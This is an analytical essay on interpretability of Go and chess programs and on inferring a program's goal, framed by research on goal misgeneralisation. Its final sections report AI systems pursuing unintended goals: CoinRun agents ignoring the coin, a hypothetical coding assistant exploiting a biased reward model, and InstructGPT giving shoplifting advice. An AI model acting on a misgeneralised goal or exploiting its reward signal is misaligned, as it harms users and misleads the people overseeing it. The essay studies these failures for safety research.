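The scores for some concepts, including threats, peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which the paper describes as a drift toward "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations for the drop in AlphaZero. The network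 may use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a linear formula can't capture. A probe's failure to find a human concept therefore doesn't show that the network uses an alien one.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A high score may mean only that the network contains something that accompanies the human concept in nearly every position. Testing on unseen positions can reveal the difference only if the two differ in some of them, but the test positions came from the same archive of human games as the training positions. Suppose someone trained a probe to read liberty counts from KataGo's network and tested it on ordinary games. The probe could score almost equally well whether the network counted liberties exactly or counted some of them twice around a loop of stones.

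A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues found that material, the total value of the pieces, best predicted the output of AlphaZero's value head early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. This is consistent with AlphaZero using these concepts, but it is only a correlation. Proving use would require changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes. It is hard to change one concept alone on a chessboard. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can change the activations directly, but that may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

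### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

The ladder study used this second method. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly puts the defender's stones in atari, driving them diagonally across the board and capturing them all at the edge. The group can escape if the defender has a stone in the right place along the path, called a ladder breaker. Wang and colleagues note that a ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns.

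Go programs had trouble with ladders for years. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives ELF OpenGo as an example of a superhuman program that often mishandled them. According to Wang and colleagues, the errors were most common early in training and with little search, but they still occurred when a program examined thousands of positions per move.

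A person can read a simple ladder by looking along the diagonal, because every reply is forced. A tree search has to follow it move by move, which can take about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a report by the Go player xela on tests of Leela Zero. If the search stays with the ladder on 80% of its tries at each step, it will reach the end of a 60-move ladder about once in 650,000 tries. At 95%, it will get there about once in 22. So a program that can't judge the ladder without searching may need an enormous search, unless its policy head strongly favours every forced move.

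Long ladders also hardly ever appear in training games, since strong players can see who would win and don't play them out. Rings are rare for different reasons, but in both cases the program has few examples to learn from. KataGo's input marks ladders, which solved the problem for that program. Leela Zero's input has no ladder markers, which is one reason Haoxing Du chose to study it in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023).

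Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without a breaker, Leela Zero's policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, this fell to 3.4%. She then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. She measured the effect as

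$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the move's probability. A result of 100% would mean that the replaced activations account for the entire difference.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five of the network's 40 layers, which changes 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. That is equivalent to lowering the ladder move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. Replacing the next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel only two board points per layer in this network, and channel 118 responds to the ladder breaker almost as soon as information about it can arrive.

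This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the channel changes the policy. But channel 118 doesn't match the human idea of a ladder breaker very well. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same. The channel may respond to stones in certain places whether or not a ladder is heading towards them, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself.

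The channel also handles only one of the four diagonal directions. Two participants in a Redwood research programme found that each of the other directions seems to have its own early indicator. A person who understands a ladder in one corner can mentally rotate the board to understand the others, but a convolutional network has to learn each direction from examples. Du used only two starting lengths for her ladders because Leela Zero was much worse at judging shorter and longer ones. The network makes roughly the same distinction as people and uses it to choose moves, but doesn't apply it reliably to unfamiliar cases.

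Passing has no location on the board, so Leela Zero's network uses the top edge to store most of its information about whether to pass, and some comes from the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that good moves in that third row would make the program more likely to pass. She tested this on four rotated copies of one position, which are equivalent under the rules, and the program was two to three times more likely to pass when the good moves were in that row. Nobody who understands Go would decide this way, but the underlying idea, that a player may pass when nothing useful remains, is ordinary.

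Researchers can also look for the wrong human concept. In the comments on Du's study, David Wu suggests that networks mostly track "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture, because the opponent first has to connect some stones to avoid being captured. The number can also depend on which enemy group the player is racing against. A probe for literal liberties might therefore score poorly on a network that tracks something expert players care about more. Wu recommends starting with eyes, since a network rarely needs to count more than two of them.

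### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people lack by starting with AlphaZero's own choices in chess, since a list of human concepts wouldn't include them. They selected positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. This made it more likely that the difference came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

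For each position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it examined and rejected. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with as few large entries as possible that satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$$

at every step $t$, where $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$ those along a rejected one. In other words, the preferred line has to contain more of the concept throughout. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

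Many such vectors describe known ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they used as a student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests the examples had something in common that a network could learn. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

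The novelty test compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. From each set, the researchers extracted the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations vary, and measured how well combinations of those directions could reproduce the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_i \beta_i\mathbf{u}^{\text{human}}_i\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_i \gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{\text{AZ}}_i\Big\|^2$$

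A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reproduce the vector better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty test runs human games through AlphaZero's network and checks whether a pattern appears in the network's representations of those games. It could therefore count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but seldom get to use it. The researchers also report that AlphaZero's games span more independent directions than human games in one late layer, 8,269 against 7,857. That 5% difference could reflect extra concepts or more varied positions.

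### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

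| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but even then the whole gain is unlikely to be luck.

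It is less certain what the grandmasters learned, because they had no comparison group like the one trained on random positions for the network student. They may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles, or what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention the first possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned more than this.

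In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of the pawns in front of Black's king into advancing, then moved the bishop to the same square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would otherwise be losing. Another puzzle for the same concept has a slow queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

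Chess players already have names for all the ideas in these two examples, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material for long-term gains, and the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant, since it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The results are good evidence that AlphaZero combines familiar ideas in ways that the best players miss. They are weaker evidence that it has a concept people lack, because nobody has yet explained what distinction the vector represents.

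### What Go players have taken from programs

The best-known possible example of a program using a Go concept that people lack is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines. But a single surprising move can't show whether the program had a new concept or had calculated better with old ones. A new concept should also explain good moves in other positions.

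*Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people study. It came to favour a simple beginner's sequence and later harder ones, an order that reminds players of their own progress. This suggests that some human ideas reflect the game itself. AlphaGo Zero also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge, which shows that people hadn't discovered everything in the game after centuries of play.

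People have since changed how they play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each area, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how the predictions shifted. They repeated this many times and gave two groups a strong link if their predictions tended to shift together, especially if the groups were close to each other. The links form a table, whose largest eigenvalue they call tension. The tension is $w$ for two groups with a link of strength $w$, and $3w$ for four groups that all have links of that strength to one another. High tension means one move can affect many places at once.

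In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. General improvement is unlikely to explain the increase, because stronger players create less tension than weaker ones. Beginners create a great deal of it through crowded local fights. Professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones. The computer tournament games in the study show the opposite tendencies, so professionals have not simply copied the programs' superficial habits.

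The timing only partly supports the paper's title. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, when programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals, so something else may have started it. The peak after 2016 fits better with players learning from programs. The measure also relies on KataGo's evaluation of the board, although the researchers checked the ownership map against Leela Zero's.

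If programs did cause the later change, they seem to have taught professionals to leave more of the board unsettled for longer. Players always had to decide whether a group needed another move, so the lesson, as with the chess grandmasters, was mainly about when to apply a familiar idea. Professionals also handle the added complexity less well than the engines do, since their error rate in balanced positions climbs steadily through the late middle game. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work that linked exposure to programs with better and more novel moves, and with convergence on fewer patterns.

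### Knowing everything a Go program knows

These findings cover small parts of what a program has learned. In *Challenge*, the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan proposed the much more ambitious goal of knowing everything the best Go program has learned about Go. He chose Go as a concrete exercise in understanding neural networks, which he considers important for building advanced AI safely.

In *All of weathersystems's Comments + Replies*, the user weathersystems asked how knowing everything the program knows differs from being able to play an even game against it. Filan replied that a person could plausibly play an even game without knowing all of it. Asked about the reverse, he imagined that someone who did know all of it could play an even game, though the program's ability to do more computation complicates this. Matching the program's strength is therefore not enough to meet the challenge.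 Neither is predicting its moves, because a copy of the network would do that perfectly without explaining them.

One objection in the discussion was that such a challenge first needs a good definition of what it means for a Go program to know something. A commenter on *Challenge* suggested a "lazy" sense of knowing, in which people would need only a system that could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, and would not have to hold it all in mind at once.

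Such a system would have to translate the program's errors as well as its knowledge. If asked about a doomed ring, it should explain why KataGo rates the ring as safe, and the explanation should let a person predict which other rings KataGo will misjudge. The players who studied KataGo's moves before the cyclic attack understood the program well enough to improve their own play, but they apparently had no such explanation.

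The ladder study gives some idea of the work involved in translating a program's concepts into human terms. Du found that 154 of the 1,024 channels in the first four layers help form the breaker indicator, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. That result covers one tactic, in one direction, at two starting lengths. A full translation would also have to explain how thousands of such parts combine, and some may have no short description in human terms.

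### Concepts that nobody can learn

Schut and colleagues' method can't find such parts, because it selects for concepts that are easy to pass on. It looks only for vectors that a linear formula can detect, discards whatever a weaker network fails to learn from a small set of examples, and then tests whether a person improves after seeing four solved puzzles. These choices are sensible for teaching chess players something new, but they make the results a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

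The five concepts on which no grandmaster improved are only weak evidence that programs use concepts people can't grasp. Each had already helped a network student, so there was probably something to learn. But only one grandmaster tried each concept, with four puzzles before studying it and about four after, and an unlucky set of puzzles could hide real progress. The players also had limited time. A convincing case would need a concept that reliably improves other networks and that many experts still fail to apply after long study. Even then, a better explanation might help them learn it.

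The scores therefore put no upper limit on the number of alien concepts. The filters pick concepts that people can learn, so the grandmasters would improve just as much whether people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned or only a tiny fraction of it.

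## What the misjudged positions show about the program's goal

Suppose an observer who doesn't know how KataGo was trained wants to work out its goal from thousands of its game records, with the value head's estimate beside every move. Winning is the obvious candidate, but other goals fit the records almost as well. She can learn more about which goal is right from one game in which KataGo loses a ring-shaped group of stones than from a great many ordinary games.

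### Three goals that fit the games

She might consider these hypotheses:

- Winning: KataGo aims to win, and falsely believes that the ring is safe.
- Ratings: KataGo aims at positions that its value head rates highly, whatever the result of the game.
- Safety: KataGo aims at something people would describe as keeping its large groups safe.

In ordinary games the value head is usually right, so a program that seeks positions the value head rates highly will choose much the same moves as one that seeks to win. Losing a large group usually loses the game, so a program whose only goal was to protect its groups would also play many of the same moves. It would play the wrong move when the best one gives up a large group for something bigger, but the observer could explain those games by adding that the program protects the stones that matter most.

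Contested rings are a better test, but she may not see one. If they occur in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, as David Wu guesses, she has at least a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 records. She would need about 3,000 records to reduce that chance to 5%.

In the 1,600-visit game described earlier, KataGo had more than fifty turns on which it could have made its ring safe, and it never did. If the safety hypothesis implies only a 10% chance of a protective move on each turn, the chance of seeing none in fifty turns is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This one game is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis, if KataGo judges safety as people do.

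That condition matters because the observer could reply that KataGo does want safe groups and wrongly believes that this one is safe. A move can test a claim about the program's goal only in combination with a claim about its beliefs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) relates this to a known difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour. No behaviour can distinguish two reward functions if one is double the other. Other pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. KataGo's possible goals differ in this second way, so the observer can make progress by finding positions where those goals would lead to different moves.

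### One position worked through

Just before White's move 189 in the same game, KataGo can still save the ring, and would then win by a huge margin. If it plays elsewhere, it loses. Suppose the value head gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning after a move elsewhere and 98% after the saving move. The table gives each hypothesis's prediction for this position, a variation on it, and the kind of position that the pass attack produces.

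| Situation | Winning | Ratings | Safety, as people judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little search to reach the capture | Plays elsewhere | Plays elsewhere | Saves the ring |
| Enough search to reach the capture | Saves the ring | Saves the ring | Saves the ring |
| KataGo is shown the capture, but would win without the ring | Makes sure of the win | Makes the highest-rated move | Saves the ring |
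| A pass would lose the game, but the value head gives 99% | Plays on | Passes | No preference |

With 1,600 visits, KataGo played elsewhere instead of saving its ring of stones, which counts against the simple form of the safety hypothesis. With far more search, it found the saving move in most of the positions that Wang and colleagues' Go expert selected. This fits both the winning hypothesis and the ratings hypothesis. The value head rates the board correctly once the ring has been captured, so a program that chose moves only by their ratings would also avoid the capture if its search reached that far.

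Showing KataGo the capture means adding the losing moves to its search tree or starting a search from a later position. Either may change its move in this game, but its weights stay the same, so it will misjudge a similar ring of stones in the next game. Further training on the lost game could correct KataGo's estimate, but an observer could describe the result as either a better belief or a changed goal.

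The last row separates all three hypotheses, and the pass attack provides the evidence. KataGo stopped making the losing pass once it had a few dozen search visits. Only the winning hypothesis predicts this, because passing endangers no large group and the value head rated KataGo's position as almost certainly won.

The ratings hypothesis has another weakness. When KataGo plays without search, the policy head alone chooses its moves, and it could choose moves that don't lead to the positions the value head rates highest. Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a program they had trained on the video game CoinRun, in levels where a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The part of the program that estimates value rated positions just in front of that wall highest. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the part that chooses actions continued through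 it all 114 times the program reached it, although the ratings were lower on the other side.

### Endings that the rules score

KataGo avoids the losing pass because its search scores finished games by the rules rather than with the value head. In the algorithm Wang and colleagues describe, the search can also return to the same finished game repeatedly, counting the result each time.

Suppose the value head gives KataGo a 99.5% chance of winning after a pass. The search then tries a pass in reply, which ends the game in a loss. If it visits that ending $k$ times, the average score of KataGo's pass becomes

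$$\frac{0.995 + k \times 0}{k+1}$$

The average is about 50% after one visit to the ending and 10% after nine. Almost any other move now looks better, even though the network's evaluation of the position hasn't changed.

Rings are harder because the end of the game is far away. In the example game, play continued for 109 moves after the ring could no longer be saved. The search may reach the capture but will seldom reach the final score, so it depends on the value head's estimate of the board after the capture. If one in every hundred positions searched comes after the capture, and the value head rates it at 5% and the others at 99%, the average rating is still about 98%. The average falls much further only when the search devotes a larger share of its visits to the losing line.

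The rules still help KataGo here because they determine which stones leave the board. The search tree therefore contains the capture whether or not the network predicted it, and the value head can usually evaluate the resulting board. Enough search redirects KataGo's play towards winning, although for some rings a billion visits is not enough.

A Go program whose search used the value head even for finished games would keep making the losing pass, however many visits it had, as long as the value head rated the final board as won. One observer could describe the program as wanting to win but holding a false belief, and another could describe it as wanting high ratings. Both descriptions would predict the same moves in every position.

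Some systems outside Go are closer to this imaginary program. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical coding assistant trained with a learned reward model, a network that predicts which of two pieces of code a programmer would prefer. No simple rule scores finished code the way the rules of Go score a finished board. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of code, nothing inside the system will correct the error.

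### A wrong goal or a failure of capability

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained program can fail in unfamiliar situations. In a capability failure, the program no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, the program gets a low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". Their CoinRun program is an example of goal misgeneralisation. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

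They argue that the distinction matters because a program with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. The two failures may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a program that plans ahead using learned models of its environment and of reward. Improving the environment model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model was biased, the improvement could make matters worse, because the program would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

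KataGo's error could reasonably be called goal misgeneralisation. KataGo stays competent against the cyclic attack, building an enormous lead and playing sensibly on most of the board. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a program to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire. They are also willing to treat a misclassified image as a sign of a wrong goal. A program that diagnosed skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and they suggest that its goal could be seen as detecting rulers. By the same reasoning, the value head's goal might be to detect groups that seem to have many liberties, including liberties that it counts twice around a loop.

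The first argument against calling this goal misgeneralisation is that the other goal is hard to name. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) requires a reward that the program maximises both in training and in the new situation, while it maximises the intended reward only in training. The program that ran past the coin met this condition because it reached the end of the level. It is hard to find anything that KataGo achieves by losing its ring. Its large group is dead, and the value head's rating of the position has collapsed. A program good at protecting groups or keeping its ratings high would have saved the ring.

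Shah and colleagues add that the program must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally call a program capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. Whether KataGo meets this condition depends on how broadly one defines the task. With training, it learned fairly quickly to beat a particular adversary, so it was capable of that. But Tseng and colleagues found new rings that worked against it after every round of training they tried, so nobody has shown that a little tuning can teach it to judge rings in general.

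The CoinRun program responded much better to more varied training than KataGo did. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues trained a program with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins wherever they were. Those programs could evidently learn to look for the coin easily once reaching the end of the level no longer worked as a substitute. The hardened version of KataGo played 18% of its games against ring-building adversaries and still misjudged new rings. That looks more like a missing ability than a preference for the wrong one of two goals it could have pursued equally well.

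More search also helps KataGo, both with rings and with the losing pass. We would expect this if the value head misjudges positions during the game but the program scores finished games correctly. More search would not protect a program whose measure of the final result was biased.

"Capability failure" is therefore the better label for the complete program, with search, though the failure is narrow and the program is otherwise very capable. KataGo plays toward the right goal but badly misjudges one kind of group. The argument for a wrong goal is stronger for the value head alone, but a definition of "goal" that includes a classifier's reliance on rulers would also include almost any systematic error. Without search, both labels lead to much the same predictions.

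### Listing candidate goals

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to infer a goal from behaviour. It starts with a list of possible reward functions $R$ and a prior probability $\eta(R)$ for each. After observing a sequence of actions $\tau$, the observer updates these to

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that a program pursuing $R$ would act in this way. They tested the method in a small grid where the only possible goals were to reach one square or another, so they could list them all. It correctly treated a program that walked to the goal's old location as pursuing a goal, with a probability of 99.99%. For a program that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was only about 7%.

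Nobody can write such a list for Go. A goal that isn't on the list has a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero however many games the observer watches. The probability goes to whichever listed goal fits best, and in ordinary games "keep large groups safe" may fit very well. But people and KataGo differ on which groups count as safe. If Wu's theory is right, an accurate description of KataGo's goal would have to say that liberties can count more than once around a closed loop. People would have been very unlikely to include that before the cyclic attack revealed the problem.

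Forming closed rings is probably not a goal in itself for KataGo, because it hardly ever forms them in self-play. Someone who saw only Wang and colleagues' pairs of edited boards, in which closing a ring can sharply change KataGo's evaluation, might mistakenly conclude that KataGo has this goal.

Adding more candidates from human vocabulary would not solve this problem, because the program may use a distinction that people have no word for. A more useful approach is to turn each candidate into predictions about particular positions and look for positions where the predictions differ. Training an adversary finds some of these positions automatically, but only those where the difference causes the victim to lose, so it would rarely reveal needless caution.

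Shah and colleagues discuss another precaution, keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. Independently trained Go programs would have given little warning about rings, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all tended to misjudge them and might well have agreed on the wrong answer.

### When nobody knows the true goal

These comparisons depend on knowing what KataGo was supposed to do. Its developer trained it to win under written rules, and anyone can apply those rules to a finished board and confirm that it lost. Even so, some Go players disputed its losses to the pass attack.

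For most systems the intended goal is much less definite. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned from harmless questions that it should always give an informative answer, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so training may have rewarded such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether this was goal misgeneralisation.
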